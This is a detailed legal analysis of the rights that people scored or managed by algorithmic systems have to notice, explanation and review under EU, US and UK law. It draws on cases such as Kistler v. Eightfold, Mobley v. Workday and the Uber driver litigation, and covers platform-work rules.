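Article 18 also limits what a lender may consider. The lender must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about the borrower's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The borrower can check the lender's explanation against this rule. If a bank admits that a person's circle of friends lowered the score, the borrower can object without knowing any statistics. Job applicants have no comparable list of permitted criteria, although equality law forbids some criteria.

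The directive covers only credit. It would not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract is a service the customer pays for monthly, not a loan.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act could help the applicant more than the GDPR, because its main rights for affected people are not limited to decisions made solely by automated means. They cover systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes employment, education, essential services, migration and law enforcement. A provider can argue that a listed system does too little to count as high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so a tool that scores job applicants will normally be high-risk.

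Article 26(11) is about notice. A deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must inform those people that they are subject to it. The supermarket would have to tell all 400 applicants about the tool, whether or not they ask and however carefully the recruiter reads. The article does not specify the wording or the timing. According to the Act's preamble, the notice should cover the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation. (Workers have a separate right to notice under Article 26(7), and separate rules apply to police use.)

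Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected people a right to an explanation. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, calls it the Act's only right for affected persons. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The person must also "consider" that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, but they don't have to prove the harm first.

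The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision". The supermarket might tell the applicant that the tool ranked the applications, that his came 212th, that the recruiter stopped reading long before she reached it, and that the tool gave heavy weight to unbroken employment. He would learn that nobody had read his application and that the gap in his work history had counted against him. A less forthcoming supermarket could say only that the tool "supported" its selection and that other candidates had more relevant experience. The courts will have to decide whether that is enough.

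Article 86 puts the duty to explain a decision on the deployer, which often doesn't know how the system works, a weakness that the SCHUFA case exposed. The quality of the explanation an applicant receives will therefore depend on the provider's instructions for use.

Article 86 also doesn't cover systems used in critical infrastructure, and EU or national law can restrict it further. It applies only "to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because borrowers have Article 18 of the credit directive. But the words "to the extent" may still let borrowers use Article 86 if it covers some element of a decision that the directive omits. The GDPR likewise takes precedence for fully automated decisions. Article 86 is therefore most useful where a person makes the decision with the help of a score, as in much of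 hiring, education and welfare.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller that takes the automated decision, including a scoring company if others rely strongly on its score | The lender | The deployer |
| Trigger | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Automated processing plays some part in assessing creditworthiness | A decision with such effects, based on an Annex III system's output, that the person considers harmful |
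| Content | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The assessment, with the logic, risks and effects of the processing | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Main limits | Trade secrets and other people's data, which an authority or court weighs | Consumer credit only | Critical infrastructure, legal restrictions, and cases that other EU law covers |
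| Available | Since May 2018 | Since 20 November 2026 | On paper since 2 August 2026, but probably not usable before 2 December 2027 |

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act, including an applicant, a bystander or a trade union, can complain under Article 85 to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision. A complaint to a data-protection authority carries more weight, because a court can fully review that authority's decision, as happened in OQ's case. It may also be hard to know where to send a complaint under the Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only a limited number of countries, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had told the European Commission by the summer of 2026 which authority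 was their point of contact.

An equality body might be able to find out more than an applicant can. Under the 2026 amendments, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents about a system through the market surveillance authority if they need them for their work. An applicant who persuades such a body to investigate could benefit from documents he has no right to see himself.

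### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, therefore postponed the rules. Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Article 26(11) is in Section 3, so the supermarket has no duty under it to tell applicants about the tool until December 2027.

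Articles 85 and 86 are in a different chapter. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* lists the provisions that have their own starting dates, and neither article is among them. Both therefore apply from the general starting date, 2 August 2026. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies not to assume that everything has been postponed.

An applicant could argue that he can already use Article 86, because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list exists. A supermarket doesn't need a technical standard to explain how it chose ten people. Lawmakers also could have postponed Article 86 but didn't. The supermarket could reply that Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and that no hiring tool is legally high-risk yet because Article 6, which makes listed systems high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1.

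The amended Article 111(2) favours the supermarket. For high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date, "this Regulation" applies to operators, a term that includes deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every hiring tool in use today was on the market before December 2027, so even if Article 86 is formally in effect, the supermarket can say that none of the Act's duties for high-risk systems bind it yet. However, Article 111(2) refers to the date on which Chapter III applies, and different parts of the chapter have different dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, takes this date to be the one for the type of system concerned, which for hiring tools is 2 December 2027.

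On the better reading, therefore, a refused applicant cannot rely on Article 86 before then. A court could disagree, since this reading makes a right that is formally in effect unusable for sixteen months. Complaints under Article 85 have been possible since August 2026, but not about breaches of duties that don't yet apply. For now, they are useful mainly against prohibited AI practices and breaches of the transparency rules in Article 50.

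Article 111(2) may also exempt systems sold after December 2027, because the decisive date, according to the preamble of the European Union's amending regulation, is when the first unit of a type and model reached the market. If a software company first sold its tool in 2026 and has not significantly changed the design, a supermarket that buys it in 2029 may not owe job applicants a notice or an explanation under the Act. Routine updates will not necessarily end this exemption, because the original Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private employers have no such deadline.

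The amending regulation does not affect the GDPR, but a separate package would change it. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (July 2026) reported that the package was still under negotiation and that agreement was expected in the first half of 2027. The Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, would let organisations refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. An organisation might then be able to refuse an applicant who wants his file as evidence of discrimination, depending on how courts interpreted "protecting". The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

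### Explanations that people can use

Even a company that wants to comply may have trouble producing a useful explanation. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining what a model does, known as explainable AI. Some estimate how much each piece of data contributed to a result, for example that a borrower's age accounted for 40 per cent of a rejection. Others build a simpler model that imitates the complex one, or search for counterfactuals. Górski argues that these methods mainly help engineers find faults in a model, and that they fail the people the law is meant to protect.

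Górski gives two reasons. The first is that lay people find the output hard to use. In one study, lawyers were unsure what to make of passages in which software had marked the parts that mattered most for its classification. Tax lawyers in another study found such explanations quite unlike the reasoning they were used to. The second reason is that the methods are approximations, and their output is not always faithful to the model. An applicant could get a precise-looking percentage that is both baffling and wrong. Górski's evidence for the first reason is indirect, since it comes from lawyers and not from rejected borrowers, but borrowers are unlikely to find the output easier.

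Górski would have companies justify their decisions rather than explain the mathematics behind them. A judge has to set out the facts and the law and connect them by an argument, but nobody expects her to describe which neurons fired as she reached her verdict. If she relied on an expert, she can't simply write that the expert decided. In the same way, a bank should say which facts about the borrower it considered, why they are relevant under the law and the contract, and how they led it to refuse the loan.

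The CJEU agrees with part of this, since it also rejected formulas as explanations. But a justification can be reasonable and still have nothing to do with what happened. Suppose the tool marked the applicant down for a gap in his work history. The supermarket could later notice from his application that he had never worked in a shop, and give that as the reason. That reason would be clear, relevant and lawful, but it would hide the fault. In CK's case, too, the problem was that the account she got did not match the assessment. The duty to describe what the company "actually applied" guards against this, and somebody must be able to check the company's account against the system's records. A sound explanation needs both a true account of what counted, which may require the technical methods, and a reason why it was allowed to count.

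Neither an explanation nor a justification includes results for whole groups. The 2026 amendments allow deployers to process sensitive data, including health data, where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. The supermarket could do this to check whether its tool puts people who have been ill at a disadvantage, but the European Union expressly created no duty to check.

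## What can people judged by an AI system find out in the United States and Britain?

The United States has no general data-protection law like the GDPR. Americans turned down by a lender or employer depend on two statutes from the 1970s, written with credit bureaus and bank managers in mind, and on newer state laws that deal with AI directly. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the article on automated decisions.

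### The right to see the file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates consumer reporting agencies, companies that assemble or evaluate information about people and sell reports on them to lenders, insurers and employers. Its sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, worried about files that people did not know existed. He described a company that kept files on 45 million Americans, with details of their drinking and adultery collected mostly from neighbours. Kistler and Bhaumik (2026) recount this history in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, which opened a lawsuit against Eightfold.

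An employer that wants to buy a report on a job applicant has to follow a fixed procedure:

1. It tells the applicant in writing that it may get a report, in a document that contains nothing else.
2. The applicant authorises this in writing. She can refuse, though the employer may then drop her application.
3. The employer certifies to the agency that it has done both, that it will follow the remaining steps, and that it will not use the report to break equality law.
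4. If it intends to reject her even partly because of the report, it first sends her a copy and a summary of her rights. The statute sets no waiting period, but many employers allow five working days.
5. After rejecting her, it sends a second notice, which names the agency and tells her that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute it.
6. If she disputes something, the agency must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever is wrong or unverifiable.

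A lender that refuses credit because of a report must afterwards send the applicant the credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it. It doesn't have to provide a separate disclosure or an advance copy of the report.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 adds a right to reasons. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under the regulation that implements the Act, it can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The duty applies whether the lender used a clerk, a scorecard or a neural network to assess the application, even if its model is too complicated to yield reasons.

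The two statutes complement each other because the FCRA treats a bad decision as the likely result of a bad record. A borrower given a reason such as "missed payments" knows what to check in her file, which may show that someone else with the same name missed them. Job applicants can get the report under the FCRA, but the employer need not say what in it counted against them, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only credit.

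The right to dispute also helps people correct inaccurate information, but not challenge how a tool judges accurate information. Suppose the FCRA applied to the supermarket's hiring tool. An applicant whose two-column layout had confused the software would see a report with no work history in it, and could have it corrected. An applicant whom the tool marked down for a gap in his work history would find the gap recorded accurately, and could not dispute whether it should have counted against him.

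### Kistler v. Eightfold

American applicants already have a right to see their AI hiring scores if the FCRA covers them. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed their lawsuit in California on 20 January 2026 to establish that it does. Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product jobs at PayPal, through a web page whose address included "eightfold.ai/careers". Bhaumik applied to Microsoft for a job in responsible AI and got an automated rejection two days later. Neither got an interview, and both say they never received the disclosure, the copy or the chance to dispute that the FCRA requires.

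Eightfold's software gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. The plaintiffs, Kistler and Bhaumik, describe how it works, largely from the company's own website. A language model first compares the applicant's CV with the job description. The software then calculates features such as the overlap in skills, the progression of job titles and how closely the applicant resembles people who have done the job well. Finally, it combines these features into a prediction. It learned to do this from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes. Recruiters see a ranked list and, according to the plaintiffs, often discard the lower part without reading it.

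The plaintiffs also allege that Eightfold keeps hidden files containing material that applicants never sent. They cite the company's own privacy policy as evidence that it uses data from LinkedIn and GitHub and infers a person's attitudes and intelligence. They have less evidence for their claim that Eightfold collected Kistler's location data and browsing activity. They make that claim "upon information and belief", a lawyers' phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove, and they would need to see the file to prove it.

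The plaintiffs argue that the score and the data behind it form a consumer report. The FCRA's definition covers information from a reporting agency that bears on someone's character, reputation or "personal characteristics" and helps an employer to assess them. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026) finds this argument stronger the more a tool judges the candidate's qualities rather than just organising facts such as job titles and dates. The plaintiffs do not have to show that the score was biased or even wrong. If Eightfold wilfully skipped the procedure, each applicant could receive between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss.

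Eightfold disputes the claims. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to dismiss the case in April 2026. It argued that employers build its software into their own systems for internal use, and that the FCRA does not regulate software that analyses information consumers have provided. An article in the National Law Review quotes the company as saying that its platform runs on data "intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers". Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* mentions another possible defence, an exemption for information solely about dealings between the consumer and whoever makes the report.

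Whether Eightfold counts as a reporting agency depends largely on where its data come from. If the software uses only what the applicant and the employer put into it, the employer is making its own assessment with a sophisticated tool. If Eightfold adds material about the applicant from elsewhere, it looks much more like a credit bureau. The question is harder if a model has been trained on a billion other people's profiles but uses only Kistler's CV to score her. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that administers the FCRA, issued guidance that favoured applicants on this point. Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) notes the guidance's focus on AI tools trained on broad data sets. As the plaintiffs quote the guidance, a company could be a reporting agency if it collects consumer data to train an algorithm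 that scores workers. But the Bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, and without it a claim based on training data alone looks considerably weaker than one based on outside data about the applicant herself.

No court has yet settled the matter. Eightfold had the case moved to federal court, where it was still at the pleading stage in late April, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a survey from around September, still treats the theory as untested.

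Even if the applicants win, they might not be able to get their scores from Eightfold. The FCRA lets people ask an agency for their file, but it exempts "risk scores or predictors" from that request, and Eightfold could argue that a Match Score is one. An applicant would be more likely to see the score through the employer, which must send her a copy of the whole report before rejecting her.

### Mobley v. Workday

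According to Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs. The jobs were with many employers, but he sued only Workday, the software supplier, where he had never applied for work. He had little evidence besides the rejections. One arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied, a detail the judge cited in 2024 when she let the case continue.

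Mobley and three other plaintiffs rely on discrimination law. They mainly claim disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group without good reason, whether or not anyone intended it. Judge Rita Lin held in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its tools. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide who choose to join. In March 2026 she rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

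Her ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case in two ways. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday's own conduct because the company allegedly designs and operates the tools at its Californian headquarters. Applicants in other states can therefore use that law too. Lin also allowed one plaintiff to argue that the software treats signs of medical leave as a stand-in for illness. This is close to the fault in the supermarket's tool, which marks people down for gaps in their work history. (She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.)

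Lin has decided only that the plaintiffs may try to prove their case. Workday calls the claims false. It told Reuters that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously (Reuters, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026).

Applicants who sue for discrimination can get information through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. Discrimination law doesn't otherwise give them a notice, a score or a copy of anything. Discovery can yield results for whole groups of applicants, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge held that lawyer–client privilege may protect bias tests that Workday ran at its lawyers' direction. Although the facts about how the tools performed are not protected, the plaintiffs' experts may have to repeat the analysis from the underlying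 data. Epstein Becker Green reported that the parties were still in discovery in September, more than three and a half years after Mobley sued Workday.

According to the Claims Journal report, there has been little litigation over hiring software, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing when employers use it. Applicants need a strong enough suspicion to sue as Mobley did. The FCRA procedure, if it applied, would give them the facts to support or dispel that suspicion.

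### State laws

Several states have passed laws that apply whether or not a supplier counts as a reporting agency. In December 2026 the main one in force for applicants is in Illinois. Since 1 January 2026, employers there have had to notify applicants and employees when they use AI in decisions about hiring, firing, discipline and some other matters. New York City has had a narrower law on hiring tools since 2021. The Illinois statute leaves the details of the notice to the state's human rights department. Draft rules from May 2026 would have required employers to disclose the product and its developer, the purpose, the types of personal data and the jobs concerned. The department withdrew them on 2 June and has not replaced them, according to Epstein Becker Green. An employer can therefore argue that "we use AI in recruitment" is enough, even though an applicant could not tell from that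 whether to write to Eightfold, Workday or someone else.

In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending, but the law never took effect. It would have given refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, a chance to correct their data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. It would also have required yearly impact assessments, which are structured studies of whom a system may harm. The legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the court suspended enforcement 18 days later with the state's agreement. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

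The new Colorado law focuses on notice and disclosure. It drops the impact assessments and the duty to run a risk-management programme, so a deployer will no longer have to do the kind of study most likely to reveal that a tool disadvantages people who have been ill. The state published draft rules for the new law on 11 August and took comments until 26 October. Once the rules are final, xAI can renew its request for an injunction, so even the January date is not certain.

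California's privacy regulator has written the most detailed rules. From 1 January 2027, businesses covered by the state's privacy law, mostly large ones, must notify people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about work, credit, housing, education or health care. The notice must explain what the technology is used for and how it works. Afterwards, people can ask about the logic applied to their data and how the business used the output. They can also opt out, but an employer does not have to offer this in hiring if its tool works as intended and does not discriminate unlawfully, or if the employer offers an appeal to a human.

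The rules apply only if the technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. To be exempt, a business needs a person who can interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. The supermarket's recruiter does not meet this test for the applications she never opens, so the applicant who scored 2.1 would have a good claim to an explanation. Even where the rules do not apply, Californians can already ask for the personal information these businesses hold about them, including inferences.

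Connecticut will require disclosures from 1 October 2027 when employers use decision software that interacts directly with applicants or employees. This may exclude tools that rank applications without any contact with the applicant. Epstein Becker Green advises employers to include the software's trade name in the disclosure, which would at least tell applicants whom to ask. Texas bans AI tools that employers use with the intent to discriminate, but an applicant could hardly show that intent without the company's internal documents.

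### Federal efforts to override the states

The Trump administration wants to replace much of this state law with lighter national rules. In Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, it told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws it considers burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the government needs either a court ruling or an act of Congress. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. By around September, the task force had not started a lawsuit, according to Epstein Becker Green, although the department had joined xAI's case against Colorado.

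The most developed proposal in Congress is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026. It would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but they could still regulate how organisations use AI, including in employment. The Illinois notice and the Californian explanation concern use, so both would probably remain in force if Congress passed the draft as written. A broader ban, which the White House recommended in March 2026, could remove them. The FCRA and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act are federal laws, so pre-emption of state law would not affect them.

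### Britain's new rules on automated decisions

Until February 2026, Britain had the same Article 22 on solely automated decisions as the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D. An organisation may now make such decisions for any ordinary lawful purpose, including its own legitimate interests. The old restrictions still largely apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A British supermarket no longer needs consent, a contract or a special law to let software reject applicants, if the software doesn't process sensitive data.

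In return, the organisation must always give the person information about the decision, let them put their side and contest the result, and arrange for a human to intervene if they ask. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. This should prevent an employer from escaping the rules by having someone click "reject" on a list that software has already sorted. But ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, which could make the test easier or harder to meet.

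British applicants keep the right to a copy of their data, which should include a score. They can also still ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Act now requires an organisation to make only a reasonable and proportionate search for the data. British courts don't have to follow the CJEU's rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet, because both came after Brexit. They may take them into account, but until a British court does so, an applicant can't be sure that an explanation must describe what the company "actually applied". Britain also has no equivalent of Article 86 of the AI Act for decisions that a person makes with the help of a score. Its public register of algorithms covers only tools used in government, so it doesn't include a supermarket's hiring software.

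### The rights side by side

| | Trigger | Timing | Content | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCRA, for jobs | The employer uses an outside agency's report | Disclosure before the report, copy before rejection | The report and, on request, the file | Correction; a lawsuit for losses or, if wilful, $100 to $1,000 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit, by any method | Normally within 30 days of a complete application | The specific main reasons, sometimes only on request | A lawsuit for losses and punitive damages |
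| Illinois | The employer uses AI in hiring or another listed decision | No detailed rule yet | That the employer uses AI | A complaint to the human rights department, then a lawsuit |
| California, from January 2027 | Technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Notice before use, explanation on request | Purpose, logic and use of the output | A complaint to the authorities, but no private lawsuit |
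| Britain | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | After the decision; access normally within a month of a request | The decision and, on request, the data and logic | Human review, a complaint or a lawsuit |

The FCRA has the best timing for job applicants, who see their own records while the employer can still change its mind. California's notice also comes early, but it describes the system in general, and applicants have to ask for information about themselves after the decision. The duty to give reasons is hardest to avoid under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which makes no exception for lenders that keep a human in charge. In Britain and California, by contrast, an employer can avoid the duty to explain by having a recruiter give real thought to each application. That may well be better for applicants than an explanation, but they can't easily check that the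 recruiter did it.

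## What must employers tell workers who are managed by AI?

Workers managed by AI can watch the system far more closely than job applicants can, because a courier sees dozens of job offers a day while an applicant sees one result. Couriers waiting outside the same restaurant can also compare what the app offered each of them, and some have a union that can ask questions for them. But a worker who suspects a fault also risks more by raising it, because the complaint goes to the company that decides who works next week. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that app drivers in a dozen countries accepted rides they thought unsafe, because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

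### The Platform Work Directive

The most detailed disclosure rules apply to companies like Uber and Deliveroo, which assign work through an app. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, about 43 million people in the EU work this way, including cleaners, carers and translators. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the EU's Platform Work Directive, gives most of its rights over algorithms to self-employed people as well as employees. The directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform can't avoid it by having a manager confirm what the software recommends, as companies can often do under the GDPR.

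A platform must disclose any monitoring system it uses or is about to introduce, including what the system tracks, why and how, and who receives the data. For a system that takes or supports decisions, the platform must list the types of decision and the main parameters, with their relative importance, and explain how a person's data or behaviour affects the result. It must also give the grounds on which it suspends accounts or refuses to pay for work. The platform must provide all this in a plain-language document, either on paper or in electronic form.

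| Recipient | Timing | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| People applying to work on the platform | Before recruitment starts | A concise account of the systems used in recruitment |
| People working through it | By the first working day, before changes that affect their work, and on request | A concise account of the systems that directly affect them, or full details of all systems if they ask |
| Workers' representatives | Before the platform uses a system, before such changes, and on request | Full details of all systems |
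| National authorities | On request | Full details of all systems |

Workers also have rights concerning particular decisions. They can ask for an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the training and authority to do so. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Only a human being may suspend or terminate an account. A worker who asks for a review must get a written answer within two weeks. (Some self-employed people, whom an older EU regulation classes as "business users", do not have these rights to an explanation and review.)

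The European Union directive also addresses the fear of retaliation. Platforms must give workers a private channel for contacting each other and their representatives, and must not monitor it. They may not dismiss workers for using their rights under the directive. If a dismissed worker shows facts that suggest retaliation, the platform generally must prove it had another reason for the dismissal.

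### Four countries on time

A directive normally binds private companies only once a country has put it into national law, and the deadline for that was 2 December 2026. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had the necessary laws. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Stawiska (2026) put the final number at four in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, since the keywords of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) list it with the other three.

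According to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026), Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the states, had called on the government to present a bill. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late in implementing a directive, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over one protecting whistleblowers. For now, a courier in Berlin has to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing German law.

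### Employers that are not platforms

The directive does not help supermarket cashiers find out how software ranks their speed at the till, because a supermarket is not a platform. Article 26(7) of the AI Act will require employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. High-risk systems include those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or allocate tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits. Lawmakers have postponed this duty, along with the other high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027, and tools already on the market by then may be exempt. The article requires employers to disclose only that workers will be subject to the system, and does not mention its parameters or their weights.

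Spain already requires more. Since 2021, Article 64 of its Workers' Statute has required companies to tell the works council, which employees elect to represent them, the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or continued employment. The rule was part of a law on delivery riders but covers other companies too. If a supermarket uses an algorithm to rank its cashiers, for example, the works council can ask what the ranking measures and how the company uses it. An individual cashier has no such right under Article 64 and has to go through the council.

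In December 2025, the European Parliament called on the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management that would require all employers to inform and consult workers and to keep humans in control of important decisions. The Parliament can't introduce such a law itself. The European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* refers to guidance on algorithmic management, which would not give workers any new rights.

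### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers had already tried to get much of this information through the GDPR. They sued Uber and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola in Amsterdam, with support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union, a British union, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers obtain their data. The drivers asked for the data the companies held on them, including the tags in their profiles, and for an explanation of how the software allocated trips and set fares. Some drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud wanted to know what they were accused of doing.

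A lower court rejected much of this in 2021, but on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely sided with the drivers. It found that Uber had closed accounts by automated decision, because staff review of these cases had been little more than symbolic. It ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to allocate trips and set fares, and Ola to disclose how it used "fraud probability scores" and profiles of drivers' earnings. The court rejected the companies' arguments that this would expose trade secrets and that the drivers were abusing a personal right for a collective campaign.

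In October 2023, an Amsterdam court held that Uber had still not given two of the drivers the explanation the order required, and imposed €584,000 in penalties.

With a full explanation, a driver might show that the "fraud" was a detour around a closed road, or have a false tag removed. Finding out whether the system underpays drivers in general requires combining many drivers' files. Researchers at Oxford later worked with drivers to combine trip records from 258 people in Britain, and found that pay had fallen after Uber introduced variable pricing. The Commission's proposal to let organisations refuse data requests made for purposes other than data protection could make such research harder, depending on the final wording.

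The Dutch data-protection authority also fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for unlawful automated decisions and insufficient information, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Uber has appealed, according to Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The case shows that drivers can get a regulator to act by complaining together, but the fine came four years after the period it covers, and the money would go to the Dutch state.

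### What representatives can see

Under the Platform Work Directive, a courier who asks for full details is entitled to the same description of the platform's systems as a union. The union gets it before the platform starts using a system, and the platform has to consult employees' representatives about introducing it. Representatives also receive the platform's data-protection impact assessment. At least every two years, they take part in an evaluation of how the system's decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment. They can also ask for the average income and weekly hours of the people who regularly work through the platform.

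Representatives can also bring an expert of their choice when they need one for a consultation. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's costs, as long as they are proportionate.

Suppose a courier stops getting Friday evening shifts. The platform explains that her reliability score fell from 90 to 70 after she missed two shifts. She did miss them, because she had flu. Her union reads the full description of the system and finds that every missed shift costs ten points, whatever the reason, and every completed shift restores one. The union's expert works out that a courier with five shifts a week needs four weeks to recover from two days of illness. The courier could ask the platform to review her own case, but the union can challenge the rule for everyone. If the union had spotted the problem during the consultation, she might never have lost the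 shifts.

In a case brought by unions, a court in Bologna, Italy, found in 2020 that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. Each rider would have noticed only that fewer shifts were available.

The directive does not expressly let the expert test the software or examine everyone's records. The platform also carries out the evaluation itself every two years, so representatives depend heavily on the figures it chooses to produce. German works councils have more power. An employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation committee, before it introduces software that can monitor employees' performance. Since 2021, German law has also treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI, and the employer pays the expert's fees.

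Employers object that consultation costs money and delays useful software, and that disclosure exposes trade secrets, customers' data and methods of detecting fraud. Secrecy is a weaker objection to informing a works council than to publishing, because EU consultation rules let employers give representatives and their experts information in confidence. But a representative may then learn why members are losing shifts and not be free to tell them. The risk that workers will use disclosed information to game a system depends on what the system measures. A supermarket that wants its cashiers to work faster has good reason to tell them it measures speed. A driver who knew exactly what triggers a fraud alert could avoid it, but the EU directive requires platforms to disclose main parameters and grounds, not every trigger.

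Workers can have their own doubts about representatives, because a union whose members mostly work full time might accept a scoring rule that disadvantages part-time couriers. Many workplaces have no representatives. Where there are none, platforms must inform workers directly about new systems, but these workers have no right to a paid expert.

### California's notice after a dismissal

The United States has no equivalent of the Platform Work Directive. The closest law is California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, it will bar employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on an automated system. If employers rely primarily on such a system, a person will have to corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel files or witness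 interviews, or with the data behind it.

The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice along with the decision. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the notice has to state:

- that the employer relied primarily on an automated system
- that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output
- whom to contact for more information, and that the employee can ask for a description of the data the system used about them
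- that the employer may not retaliate

The notice doesn't have to include the score, the reason for the decision or the name of the software. An employee who asks for the data will get a "meaningful, objective description" of it. An earlier version of the bill would have given workers a copy of the last 12 months of data and let them sue. It also covered the "deactivation" of "workers", while the final law covers the dismissal of "employees". The final wording probably leaves out most app drivers, who generally count as contractors in California, although they are especially exposed to automated dismissal. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

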